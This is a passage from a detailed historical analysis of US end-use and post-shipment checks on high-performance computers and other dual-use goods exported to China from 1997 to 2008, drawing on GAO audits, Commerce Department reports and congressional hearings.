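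The Information Office also argued that China already controlled the use of imported technology. Under Chinese rules, a buyer who had given an end-use statement could use the goods only for the stated purpose and could not send them to a third country without the exporting country's permission. The office wrote that years of practice had proved the government's management "serious and effective", but it offered no cases or figures. American officials wanted visits so that they would not have to take such a claim on trust. The office cited China's national weather center, which had imported a Cray supercomputer in 1995, as an example of a harmless buyer, but Washington was more worried about telephone companies and research institutes.

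### What later visits showed

Later practice supports Commerce on the question of who attended the visits, and the House committee on who controlled them.

After the first computer visit, BXA conducted two more, according to a statement archived by BIS. In October 2000, Commerce announced its hundredth end-use check in China. It said that a BXA representative visited the end user in such checks, and that most of the hundred had been on HPCs. DeBusk said at the time that MOFTEC and "our representative in the American Embassy" had cooperated well. Although China kept its right to withhold invitations, it issued many. Commerce had an interest in showing Congress progress, and its statement does not make clear whether MOFTEC staff led the visits. Even so, the arrangement had some value because it let American officials see dozens of computers.

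China may also have allowed visits to companies with questionable records. Cupitt and Murayama write that one of the first visits was to a computer company that had allegedly given the US authorities letters of compliance that the Chinese authorities had not signed. The company's Chinese representatives had reportedly sold its products on the domestic market with little concern for who would use them. Cupitt and Murayama use "allegedly" and "reportedly" where they have only one source, so this is weak evidence.

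Beijing still chose which computers American officials could check. Reinsch himself complained in the Commerce Department's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) that a destination country "can pick and choose which computers it permits us to see". He blamed Congress, because the law required a visit to every HPC and Commerce lacked the staff for that, which let host governments decide which visits took place. He wanted American officials to be able to select the cases that mattered.

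Asking for ten visits to doubtful buyers, instead of hundreds to all buyers, would have helped Commerce only in part. A refusal would have stood out, and China could not have offset it by approving visits to banks. But China would still have been free to refuse all ten. It also held to the cut-off date, and in 1999 Commerce still thought it pointless to request visits to computers exported before the arrangement.

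DeBusk praised MOFTEC but said that carrying out the arrangement was "an on-going process that requires improvement". American officials were blunter once they had better terms. In October 2004, six months after the two governments agreed on new procedures, USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* reported that China was "finally" allowing checks, after frustrating Commerce's teams for years before the agreement. The House committee had predicted that sort of trouble when it objected to Chinese discretion.

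The six-month limit is harder to judge. Commerce's announcements of 1999 and 2000 do not give the time between a computer's arrival and the visit, so they do not show whether China enforced the limit. Without the memorandum, it is also impossible to tell whether the limit was a written term, whether China had accepted a deadline for its answers, or whether the text put MOFTEC in charge of the visits. If these were written terms, American negotiators had accepted them and could change them only by negotiating again, but if they were Chinese practice, MOFTEC could relax or tighten them from one visit to the next. Even the memorandum would not show how often China refused visits or let the time run out. That would require Commerce's file of requests and the answers it received.

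## November 1997 to October 2000: how many checks were done

In September 1999 GAO analyzed Commerce's first annual report to Congress on its PSVs. The figures cover computers that US companies exported between 18 November 1997 and 17 November 1998.

| Destination | HPCs exported | PSVs completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
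| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| All countries | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China received almost half of the computers, but Commerce completed only one visit there. In the other countries, it checked 103 of 199 machines, or 52 percent. Seven of the 199 did not need a visit because the order was never completed or the law did not cover the final destination. Excluding them, the rate is 54 percent. India had the highest rate of the four main buyers, although it was turning American officials away from some sites at the time.

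The gap between China and other countries was wider than these percentages show. Congress had set no deadline for a PSV, and Commerce usually waited some months after delivery before asking for one, so many machines were not yet due for a check. Commerce had requests pending for 32 of the 96 unchecked computers outside China and had scheduled checks of another 55 for the coming year. In China, it had requests pending for three machines and nothing scheduled for the other 187.

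### Why 190 computers in China went unchecked

Exporters had shipped 105 of the 190 computers before the June 1998 arrangement, and China would not allow visits to them. Any that left the United States before 3 February 1998, when the notice procedure began, had not gone through the ten-day review in Washington either.

Another 82 computers arrived after the arrangement but without a Chinese end-user certificate. American officials could not check these machines, both because of Beijing's terms and because US rules did not yet require certificates for unlicensed sales. Commerce could have changed the rules without any further concession from China, but took more than six months after the summit to do so.

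Requests to check the last three computers were pending. If China had approved all three at once, the share checked would have risen to 2 percent.

Commerce published the missing requirement on 14 January 1999 in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1999). License Exception CTP (composite theoretical performance, the quantity measured in MTOPS) let companies ship HPCs to civilian buyers without a license. The new rule required exporters using this exception to obtain a Chinese end-user certificate before shipping an HPC to China, whatever the computer's price. It also ended a $5,000 exemption from certificates for sales that did need a license. Covering cheap machines mattered because by the end of 1999 several desktop workstations costing less than $5,000 exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

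According to GAO, the requirement applied only to computers shipped after 11 February 1999. The gap therefore lasted through the first twelve weeks of Commerce's second reporting year.

MOFTEC had few people for this work. Cupitt and Murayama describe an Export Control Division of ten people, rather than the reported office of five, and it also reviewed China's own exports of sensitive goods. Its parent department began 1998 with about forty staff and reportedly lost 30 percent of them. The certificates alone should not have overwhelmed the division, since the ministry already issued thousands of import certificates a year and US companies sent China only a few hundred HPCs. Accompanying American officials to hundreds of sites across the country would have been much more work.

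China also did not issue certificates for companies that were not legal entities under Chinese law, according to a version of BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* archived in 2004. Exporters had to submit a US form for them instead. This satisfied US licensing rules, but if MOFTEC insisted on its own certificate before arranging a visit, US officials would still have been unable to check these companies' computers.

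### What favorable results could prove

Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. That total left out a check on two HPCs sent to a distributor, who had sold them to a military user in apparent violation of US rules. Commerce had opened an investigation and listed the check as unfinished. With those two machines included, officials had looked into 106 computers and suspected that two, or about 2 percent, had been diverted.

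The two computers were not in China. In its breakdown, GAO put cases under investigation in a category that contains no Chinese machines. Only one visit was completed in China, so the absence of a Chinese case is almost no evidence of how many diversions took place there.

A small number of visits can be informative if the visitors choose the sites at random. Suppose that 19 of the 191 computers in China had gone to military users, and that a visit always exposed a diversion. One random visit would find a diverted machine with a probability of 19/191, or 10 percent. The chance that 20 visits to different machines would all miss is the product of twenty fractions, starting with 172/191 for the first visit and 171/190 for the second. The chance of finding at least one diverted machine is therefore

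1 − (172/191 × 171/190 × … × 153/172) ≈ 0.89, or 89 percent.

With 27 visits it would pass 95 percent. Commerce could thus have detected diversion on this scale without visiting every computer, as Congress required.

Rare diversions are much harder to catch. If four of the 191 computers had been diverted, close to the 2 percent that Commerce suspected among the machines it had examined, 20 random visits would have a 36 percent chance of finding at least one. Commerce would need 83 visits for a 90 percent chance. A sample can show that diversion is not widespread, but it may easily miss a single computer diverted to a weapons laboratory.

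These probabilities do not apply if the host government picks the sites. A ministry that knows which 19 computers are in military hands can open only the other 172 to inspection. American officials could then visit all 172 without finding a diversion, and their results would be as favorable as if nobody had diverted anything.

A reseller could deceive the Chinese government as easily as the US government, so the ministry might not have known about every diversion. Visits on Chinese terms could have uncovered such a case by luck, but they were least likely to reveal a diversion that the Chinese state had arranged or approved.

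Washington could have recovered some of the lost information by choosing sites at random and counting refusals. In a random sample of 20 of the 191 computers, about two would have been diverted. If China had refused checks on those two and allowed the other 18, Commerce would have known which sites to investigate. This would have worked only if China rarely refused checks for other reasons. In the first year, 187 of the 191 computers were off limits because of their delivery date or missing paperwork, so Commerce could learn nothing about the buyer from a refusal.

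### The second year and the hundredth check

Access improved in the second year. The Commerce Department reported in December 1999 that it had made 46 end-use checks on HPCs in China since November 1998 without problems. The number of exports had risen by more than the number of checks. US companies sent 473 HPCs to China in the same period, about ten for every check.

Across all 50 Tier 3 countries, Commerce counted nearly 700 exports and more than 240 checks. Excluding China, there were about 225 exports and almost 200 checks. Some of those checks were on computers from the year before, so the share of the 225 that Commerce had checked was lower than nine in ten. Outside China, checks roughly kept pace with exports, while in China the number of unchecked computers grew by more than 400.

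Reinsch complained in the same announcement that host countries could choose which computers to show. The clean record of the 46 Chinese sites would have been strong evidence if Commerce had chosen them at random. If a tenth of the 473 computers had been in the wrong hands, 46 random visits would have had less than a 1 percent chance of missing them all.

Most of that year's visits in Tier 3 countries were to banks, telecommunications providers, insurance companies and railroads. Some buyers received several visits because they had ordered several machines and the law required a separate check for each. A second trip to the same bank raised the count but gave Commerce little information. Visits to telephone companies were more useful, at least in China, where American arms control officials suspected these companies of links to the military.

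Checks on other goods turned up problems more often. In fiscal 2000, American officials made 684 PSVs worldwide on exports of all kinds, and 45 of them, or 7 percent, led to further enforcement action, according to the *Export Enforcement* chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's annual report. The next fiscal year, the figure was 156 of 689, or 23 percent. HPC checks outside China had also produced very few problems, so the clean record in China need not be suspicious. Many of the buyers were probably what they appeared to be.

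According to the annual report of the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), the hundredth end-use check in China took place in September 2000, and the bureau's export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing made numerous visits that year. Commerce announced the hundredth check a month later in BXA's *Commerce Department Completes 100th End Use Check in China* (2000), which covered US-licensed goods in general and gave no separate number for HPCs.

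According to the announcement, "most" of the hundred checks were of computers, which means at least 51. American companies had exported 664 HPCs to China in the two reporting years up to November 1999, so the computer checks done by the following autumn equalled roughly 8 to 15 percent of that number. The true share of all machines subject to the law was lower, because exports continued during 2000. Commerce called the hundredth check a milestone, and the total was a real improvement on the one computer visit in the first year. The department also acknowledged that it was still working with MOFTEC on "remaining checks".

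On 20 December 2000, Commerce sent Congress its third annual report, which covered the year to 17 November. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Enforcement* for fiscal 2001 mentions the report but does not give the number of computers or visits in China. The annual reports contained sensitive business information, and Commerce did not release them to the public.

The Commerce Department seems never to have caught up. By November 1999, about 617 HPCs in China had not been checked. In February 2002, GAO told the House Armed Services Committee that, according to a Commerce official, Chinese restrictions had produced a backlog of about 700 post-shipment visits.

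### Was it worth asking to see the older machines?

Commerce told GAO in 1999 that seeking visits to computers that had arrived in China before the arrangement or without certificates would be futile and a poor use of limited staff. Its officials said that they had already taken enforcement agents off investigations to carry out the PSVs that Congress demanded, and that rising computer speeds and falling prices would soon make the task impossible. They added that the administration was about to raise the speed limits, so many of the older machines would no longer need a license even for a military buyer.

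GAO agreed about the effect of the new limits, but replied that the law required a PSV of every HPC exported since November 1997. On staffing, GAO replied that Commerce could not name any check on other goods that it had dropped to visit computers, and had no analysis of when the task would become impossible.

Commerce's two main arguments are also hard to reconcile. If Beijing refused a request, no agent would travel and the attempt would take little more effort than writing a letter. A visit would take up much staff time only if Beijing agreed, in which case the request would not have been futile. A better argument would have been that hopeless requests might exhaust the patience of a small Chinese office and delay the visits it was willing to arrange. GAO does not report that Commerce made this argument.

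GAO did not dispute Commerce's prediction that China would refuse. It was defending the law as Congress had written it, but that law did not oblige China to allow the checks. Formal requests could at least have produced a list of refusals by site and date, which American officials could have used in later negotiations. Commerce gave Congress a blanket explanation that did not distinguish between sites such as banks and missile institutes.

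Later objections gave some reason to worry about older sales. After the notice procedure began, US agencies objected to nine proposed exports to buyers who had previously received HPCs without a license. Four of the buyers were in China, and the agencies feared that telephone companies and universities would pass the new computers to military or weapons-related users. Commerce pointed out that the nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO accepted that the proportion was small but thought the cases showed the value of the notices. Neither the law nor the arrangement gave American officials a way to inspect computers that had arrived before November 1997.

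By May 2000, Commerce had still not visited any HPC that reached China before the arrangement, as GAO told a Senate committee.

### Raising the thresholds

The number of computers that Commerce had to visit soon began to shrink for another reason. On 1 July 1999, five weeks after the House Select Committee published its report, the Clinton administration announced higher speed limits for sales to Tier 3. More increases followed, and by early 2001 the limits in MTOPS had changed as follows:

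| Change | License needed above, civilian buyer | License needed above, military buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 rules | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The higher military limits of 1999 and 2000 took effect about six months after the President announced them. In October 2000, the Federal Register rule *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

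The PSV threshold rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000 because Congress had linked it to the threshold for exporters' notices, which was due to reach 12,500 that August. Commerce no longer had to verify a large part of the Chinese trade, which was mostly in slower machines. It could therefore fulfill more of its obligation for new sales without better access to Chinese sites.

In the official notice of the first increase, the administration gave wide commercial availability as the reason computers up to 6,500 MTOPS had become "uncontrollable" (Federal Register, 1999). The President conceded in his report to Congress that the newly freed range included machines useful for designing advanced aircraft, detecting submarines and processing radar data. If the Chinese military could easily buy or assemble such computers elsewhere, inspecting American machines would not keep it from getting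 the capability.

GAO doubted that the administration had shown this. The administration had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and it had based the new limits on manufacturers' forecasts for Intel processors due in mid-2000 instead of on actual sales. Most of the supply still came from American companies. GAO also noted that US engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. From January 2000, exporters could sell machines in that range to the Chinese military without a license. The same applied to servers as fast as the one in Changsha, provided the exporter had no reason to know that the buyer worked on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

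GAO agreed with the administration about the general trend. Clusters of ordinary computers were making the speed of each machine a poor guide to what its owner could do. GAO concluded that the government should first work out which military uses it wanted to prevent, and then decide which computers to control. That analysis might have justified no longer relying on MTOPS alone.

### What Congress did

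Congress had six months to review the first increase, and the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing on 28 October 1999. Its chairman, Floyd Spence, had helped write the notice requirement. In the published record (House Committee on Armed Services, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 2000), he defended the requirement by saying that agencies had demanded a license application for more than a tenth of the sales exporters reported.

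Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, told the committee that the process had "performed brilliantly". He said that at a threshold of 6,500 MTOPS, at least 100 American HPCs were virtually certain to reach military or weapons sites in countries such as India, China, Russia and Pakistan. That figure is close to the 101 objections that agencies had raised in the first thirteen months of notices, but the two numbers measure different things, because an objection reflected a suspicion about the buyer and sometimes a foreign policy concern.

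Ike Skelton, the senior Democrat on the committee, wanted Congress to have time to study the security risks but worried that 180 days might be too long when the technology changed so quickly. Congress let the increase take effect.

Congress had already asked for more oversight that month. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2000 required the inspectors general of the departments involved, who are partly independent internal auditors, to review export controls every year. A year later Congress also told them to follow up on their earlier recommendations, as the Inspectors General of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, and State (2001) noted in their second-year review. The reviews could expose weak enforcement by the US government but could not force China to allow on-site checks.

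In January 2001, shortly before Clinton left office, the government raised the limit again, from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. The same rule (Federal Register 2001) changed the speeds at which exporters to China needed certificates and at which sales to Tier 3 required notices and post-shipment reports. GAO found that the President had not adequately justified the decision, because his report to Congress did not cover all the important military uses of the faster machines or assess their effect on US security, both of which the law required. George W. Bush's administration announced another change in January 2002. BIS guidance archived two years later required post-shipment reports on licensed HPCs only above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original threshold.

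Notices for Tier 3 ended on 20 March 2001. They had affected far more sales to China than visits had. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters notified Commerce of 503 planned HPC sales to China, and the agencies required a license application for 59 of them. They approved nine, denied three and returned the other 47 without action. Returning an application in effect blocked the sale, though some exporters substituted a computer slow enough to need no license. The denials in China involved research institutes with reported links to military or weapons work. The agencies reviewed sales in Washington before the computers left the country, so they did not need Chinese consent.

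In 2001 and 2002 Congress considered but did not pass two bills to replace the lapsed Export Administration Act, the main law on exports with both civilian and military uses. According to GAO, section 506 of both bills would have provided for stronger post-shipment monitoring and clear consequences for countries that refused it. The 1997 act had no penalty for refusal. The legislation would also have authorized $4.5 million for end-use checks and money for ten more investigators overseas.

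The older duty to verify remained in force. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1997 act.

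## 2001 to 2004: the talks that produced new visit procedures

The bills that would have set consequences for countries refusing visits never became law, so the Commerce Department had to seek better access under its existing powers. In January 2002 its officials described the problem to the U.S.-China Commission, which Congress had charged with examining relations with Beijing. William Reinsch and Stephen Bryen chaired the hearing together. Reinsch had defended the 1998 arrangement as under secretary, and Bryen had argued against him before the Senate in 1997.

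### Why the 1998 arrangement did not settle the matter

Commerce had made 42 end-use checks in China in the previous twelve months, mostly visits to HPCs after delivery, according to the U.S.-China Commission's *Export Controls and China* (2002). Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, could not recall a completed check that had failed. He had more trouble getting checks done. When Reinsch asked whether the obstacle was logistics, resources or the Chinese government's cooperation, Garcia said it was all three.

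At 42 checks a year, Commerce would have needed about 17 years to clear its backlog of about 700, even if American companies had stopped selling computers to China. The backlog was partly due to US law, which Commerce read as still requiring a visit to every machine that had been above the threshold when it was exported. Garcia's agents therefore had to ask China to show them machines such as a 6,000-MTOPS computer at a travel agency, although by then Chinese buyers could import a computer that was fourteen times as fast without a license.

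Such requests got in the way of the checks that Garcia considered important. Patrick Mulloy, a member of the commission, asked why he did not send his agents to the most sensitive sites first. Garcia replied that the Chinese were "basically setting the schedule" for each trip. Commerce had also picked a few goods other than computers and asked to see them, and it waited a long time for those visits. Another member, Michael Wessel, was not surprised that the visits China allowed had mostly gone well.

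The number of visits then fell. Kenneth Juster, Reinsch's successor, told reporters in October 2003 that his bureau had made about ten visits that year and found no wrongdoing, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China* (2003). Even if one buyer in ten had diverted its goods, inspectors making ten random visits would have had a 35 percent chance of finding no diversion.

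Chinese restrictions probably account for part of the fall in checks. Commerce officials told GAO that China limited the number of checks each year. Commerce may also have asked for fewer visits because, under the higher thresholds, it no longer had to check most new computers.

### What other governments allowed

GAO's auditors spent a year on their review of PSVs, which they published in January 2004. They interviewed officials in China, Hong Kong and India and watched a Commerce team at work in Russia. The four governments gave American officials very different access:

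| Host | Rules for a visit | Access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| China | Commerce had to follow a set protocol to arrange and conduct it | Limited number of checks a year, according to Commerce officials |
| India | Some restrictions | Refused some sites and goods until 2003; opened every requested site in May 2003 |
| Russia | No notice to the government, no limit on the type of goods | Always admitted the visitors, though some state bodies wanted to clear visits in advance |
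| Hong Kong | No notice to the authorities | Let US officials check any goods they wanted |

Russia was also a nuclear rival of the United States, so rivalry alone does not explain China's restrictions. The argument from sovereignty is even harder to reconcile with Hong Kong, which had been under Chinese sovereignty since 1997 but let American officials visit companies without notifying anyone. Hong Kong ran its own export controls, and its easier access to American technology depended on Washington's confidence in them. Beijing could tolerate foreign inspectors on Chinese soil, at least where a local government had a strong commercial reason to admit them.

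China had the tightest rules and also received the most licenses. Of the 7,680 licenses that Commerce approved in fiscal 2000 to 2002 for what GAO called "countries of concern", 2,644 were for China, or about a third. These countries were 14 states that appeared on several US government lists of countries linked to terrorism or the spread of weapons. Commerce named Hong Kong, Russia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among its priorities for future checks, but not China.

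### How much a visit was worth

Better access would have solved only part of the problem, because the checks themselves were often weak. The 428 PSVs that GAO reviewed equalled about 6 percent of the licenses for countries of concern, but some of those visits were to goods exported without a license, so the share of licenses checked was somewhat lower. Officials rated about 351 of the checks (82 percent) favorable.

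Those favorable ratings include the 62 checks in which no agent saw the goods. Officials also made 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of at the company using the goods, and gave 57 of these a favorable rating. Because the two groups may overlap, between 232 and 289 checks ended with a favorable rating from officials who had visited the user and seen the goods. That is 54 to 68 percent of all checks, well below the official 82 percent.

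Nearly all the licenses carried conditions, such as a ban on military use or on connecting a machine to a wide-area network. Nine of the 25 companies GAO's auditors interviewed in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia said that American officials had never asked about the conditions. Only five had a copy of them. When the auditors asked one Indian company for its copy, it gave them the sales contract. An agent who doesn't ask about the conditions can confirm where the goods are but learns little about whether the buyer is complying with the license.

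GAO also surveyed the agents who made the visits, and 26 of 35 replied. About two-thirds found it easy to judge whether a buyer of digital computers was complying, so HPCs were among the simpler goods to check. But more than three-quarters had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Their confidence about computers is also hard to reconcile with the Energy Department laboratories' earlier warning that a user can easily conceal what a computer is used for.

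One of the most careful checks took place in China. In February 2003, engineers from the Commerce and Defense Departments spent a day studying a set of chipmaking tools and how a company could break the license conditions. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. A license condition for such tools might limit how small the features on the user's chips could be, which an engineer can test more easily than a general promise of civilian use. Thorough inspection was therefore possible in China before the new procedures, if Beijing admitted people who understood the equipment.

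Unfavorable checks had limited consequences. Worldwide, 81 of them led Commerce to put 53 companies on an internal watch list, but those companies could still obtain licenses. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment verification. A senior official described an unfavorable check as the opinion of two individuals, unlike a licensing decision, which several agencies reviewed.

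Commerce generally accepted GAO's recommendations for better training and written notice of license conditions, but rejected its conclusion that PSVs gave only limited assurance. The department argued that GAO had exaggerated the role of visits in enforcing licenses and underestimated their value for later licensing decisions. GAO replied that Commerce had called the visits the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export in its own guidance. GAO's case was stronger, because Commerce officials had told its auditors that other sources mattered more for licensing. However, GAO's results are totals for eight countries, so they reveal weaknesses in the American method but cannot show how honest Chinese buyers were.

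### Licenses as a lever

Commerce could not punish China for refusing a visit, but it could make licenses harder to get. In his *Keynote Address* (2001) to exporters that October, Juster said that export controls were moving from mainly "list based" to partly "end-use based", so more would depend on who the buyer was and what it did with the goods. He was speaking of export controls in general, but such a policy needs reliable information about buyers, which was scarce in China. In Congress, the opening statement at House hearings in 2001 urged the new administration to insist on effective PSVs in China.

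By January 2002 Garcia's office was putting pressure on individual buyers, as he told the U.S.-China Commission. If China did not arrange a visit within 60 days to a site Commerce had chosen, the office withdrew the request. Before agreeing to that buyer's next license, the office required a satisfactory visit by US officials to the earlier shipment and a pre-license check for the new one, so a delay by the Chinese ministry could block a Chinese company's next purchase.

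This method could not work for most computers because they needed no license, and President Bush had just announced a further rise in the speed limit, to 190,000 MTOPS. It was more useful with chipmaking equipment. Lisa Bronson, a Defense Department official, told the same hearing that Beijing had made its own microelectronics industry one of its highest priorities, and that companies needed licenses to send manufacturing equipment for new chip plants. By 2002, Washington therefore had more bargaining power over other goods than over the computers that had started the dispute.

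Juster made the threat public on 20 October 2003. He said his bureau could freely visit buyers in 85 countries, but China had made such visits difficult. According to FreightWaves, he warned that unless access improved, the bureau would be less able to approve sales to some Chinese buyers. The trade at stake had grown. In January 2002, Commerce's James Jochum had put the value of approved exports at $175 million to $500 million a year, but licensed exports to China in 2002 were worth more than $2.8 billion.

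### The exchange of letters

The two governments were already negotiating when Juster issued his warning. In September 2003 a MOFCOM official told GAO that an arrangement under discussion would widen the range of goods that PSVs could cover. This implies that China was limiting visits by type of goods, although Reinsch had told the Senate in 1998 that the Americans had insisted on being able to check anything.

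In December 2003 President Bush and Premier Wen Jiabao agreed to make higher US exports to China a priority. They also raised the rank of the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, where the two governments discussed trade disputes. The commission met on 21 April 2004 under Vice Premier Wu Yi, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans and US Trade Representative Robert Zoellick. Evans and Zoellick watched as Juster and a Chinese vice minister of commerce signed the new understanding on end-use visits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2004*. The understanding was an exchange of letters between Juster and the vice minister, according to the bureau's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006).

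The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the outcome but did not publish the letters. According to its *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004), the understanding set procedures for visits and gave the two sides a way to consult on any other problems. It applied to controlled "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Juster later mentioned an agreed schedule of visits.

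The announcement left out details that would determine how useful these terms were. Commerce did not say how many visits China would allow each year, how quickly China had to answer a request, or who would choose the sites. It did not mention China's 1998 condition that visits take place within six months of delivery. It also did not explain whether its officials could now see the roughly 700 computers on the old list, or what would happen if China refused a visit. The consultation mechanism let Washington complain about a refusal but did not give it a right to enter.

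Chinese paperwork probably remained part of the procedure. In 2004 exporters had to obtain a MOFCOM end-user certificate for goods that needed a license for national security reasons, but not for most other licensed goods. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring certificates for more licensed goods, which it expected would make visits under the 2004 understanding easier to arrange.

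### Why China agreed

American officials credited the link between access and licenses with producing the agreement. Juster told exporters in October 2004 that only countries that allowed adequate checks could expect more flexible licensing. The policy gave Chinese companies that wanted American equipment a reason to favor visits. The timing also fits this explanation, since Juster's warning came six months before the agreement.

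There is little sign that Commerce carried out the threat on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 1,336 licenses for China in the fiscal year that began three weeks before the warning, compared with 936 in calendar 2001. China received more licenses than any other country. The bureau could have held back licenses for particular companies, as Juster had said it would, which the totals would not show.

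Refusing licenses would also have hurt the United States. Jochum had told the U.S.-China Commission that if an American company could not sell, a European or Asian competitor often would, and Washington would then lose any chance to monitor the goods. Beijing knew that other suppliers existed, so the threat to refuse licenses was most credible for goods that China could not easily buy elsewhere.

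India, by comparison, opened its sites to US checks in May 2003, and by September 2004 the United States had eased several controls in return for Indian measures against proliferation and diversion. It took the headquarters of India's space agency off the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties to which exports need a license that is often refused. China received no such specific concession in the published terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in one passage that the understanding "will allow for" more high-technology exports to China, and in another only that it hoped for such exports.

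On 8 March 2004, shortly before the agreement, President Bush made the certifications that Congress required for seven licenses to export missile-related equipment or technology to China. Commerce had approved only two such exports between 1999 and January 2002. No official connected the licenses with the talks on visits, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

Trade politics best explain why the agreement came in April. Both governments needed results from the first meeting of the upgraded trade commission. The understanding on visits was one of eight documents prepared for the signing ceremony, along with others on food safety, shipping and trade fairs. Washington had imposed quotas on some Chinese textiles in December and was complaining about the trade imbalance. China wanted recognition as a market economy under US antidumping law, and obtained a working group on the subject. Easier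 visits could increase American sales without opening another Chinese industry to imports. But trade politics cannot explain the whole change, because the talks on visits had begun before Bush and Wen met.

China's own export control reforms are a weaker explanation. In January 2002 Vann Van Diepen of the State Department complained that Beijing still lacked comprehensive controls on missile exports. By October 2004 China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Joining suggests a change of attitude, because Chinese officials had told Cupitt and Murayama in 1998 that they distrusted such informal supplier groups. But the group's rules cover what its members sell abroad, and did not oblige China to let American officials inspect what Chinese companies had bought.

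Pressure over licenses probably brought China into serious talks, and the trade meeting gave both sides a deadline. This account rests almost entirely on American sources who had reason to present the agreement as a success for their policy.

### The first months

According to USINFO, Juster told reporters in October 2004 that American teams were visiting sites without "any resistance" and on the schedule worked out in April. They had so far found no diversions. Access had improved since January 2002, when requests for the most important checks had gone unanswered for months.

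Officials had also reported no diversions in 2002 or 2003. Juster did not say how many visits had taken place since April. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 647 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2004, 401 of them post-shipment verifications and 246 pre-license checks, but did not say how many took place in China.

The bureau had meanwhile gained another means of pressure. Its Unverified List publicly named foreign parties whose existence or legitimacy it could not confirm. Exporters could not see the older watch list. In fiscal 2004 the bureau removed six companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them and added five that its officers had been unable to check. It did not give the companies' countries. A listed company could lose American suppliers because its government had refused a visit, so it had its own reason to want the inspectors admitted.

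## 2005 to 2024: checks under the 2004 understanding

The 2004 understanding still governed American visits in China almost twenty years later. Its text is classified, and its terms became public piece by piece, mostly through complaints from Americans. One early complaint concerned a program meant to make exports to China easier.

### The Validated End-User program

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) introduced the Validated End-User program for companies in China with a record of purely civilian work. American suppliers could ship certain controlled goods to an approved company without a license for each sale. Commerce expected to shift time from familiar customers to unfamiliar ones. It approved the first five companies in October 2007. They had accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006, and three of them, including the chipmaker SMIC, could receive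 equipment or materials for making chips under the program.

In exchange, each company promised to use the goods only for civilian purposes at approved sites, to keep records and to admit US officials for "on-site reviews". These reviews could cover more than a PSV, which usually concerned one shipment and the terms of its license. For instance, officials could check whether a company's customers were the ones it had listed. Commerce also planned to review each company on paper every six months, using export data, the company's own reports and intelligence. According to GAO, officials approved the first five companies without visiting them because they already knew the companies from years of license applications.

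The companies had promised to admit visitors, but in the same month as the first approvals, MOFCOM announced that Chinese organizations needed its permission to host foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls. It also asked Commerce not to approve more companies until the two governments agreed on terms for the reviews. Some commenters on the draft rule had predicted that MOFCOM would refuse to allow checks on these companies.

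A senior MOFCOM official told GAO in March 2008 that the reviews could take place under the 2004 understanding or under a new agreement. Under the 2004 understanding, China required an end-user certificate for an American visit. US rules have called this certificate an End-User Statement since 2007. Companies in the new program needed no license, so US rules did not require them to have a certificate. Commerce had faced the same problem in 1998, when most HPCs reached China without the document needed for a visit.

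In April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to obtain certificates voluntarily. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers preferred to keep using licenses because the certificates meant extra work and delay. By June, only one of the three companies cleared for chipmaking goods had received any of these goods under the program. About 94 percent of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China still went under licenses.

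GAO recommended in September 2008 that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an agreement on the reviews and how to conduct them. *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* (Mark, 2008) quotes Commerce's reply that GAO's "fundamental premise" was incorrect. Commerce said that the 2004 understanding provided a framework for all export control inspections in China, and that it was negotiating an addendum for the new program.

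Commerce's argument had merit, since MOFCOM itself had named the 2004 understanding as an acceptable basis. But Commerce had apparently conducted no on-site reviews in the program's first fifteen months. It had asked for one, found Chinese officials receptive, and then agreed with MOFCOM to postpone it while the talks continued. Washington was responsible for some of the delay, because its procedures for choosing companies to review were still in draft, and Commerce's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for carrying out a review.

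Ordinary visits to chip plants were also uncommon. From fiscal 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China and made a post-shipment verification (PSV) a condition of 903 of them. It did not let GAO publish how many of these visits took place, arguing that the numbers could show violators what it checked most often, although such numbers had been public before. GAO had seen the withheld numbers but wrote only that the 2004 understanding had expanded the number of visits China allowed and that visits to this equipment "remain limited".

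### Who made the visits, and how long they took

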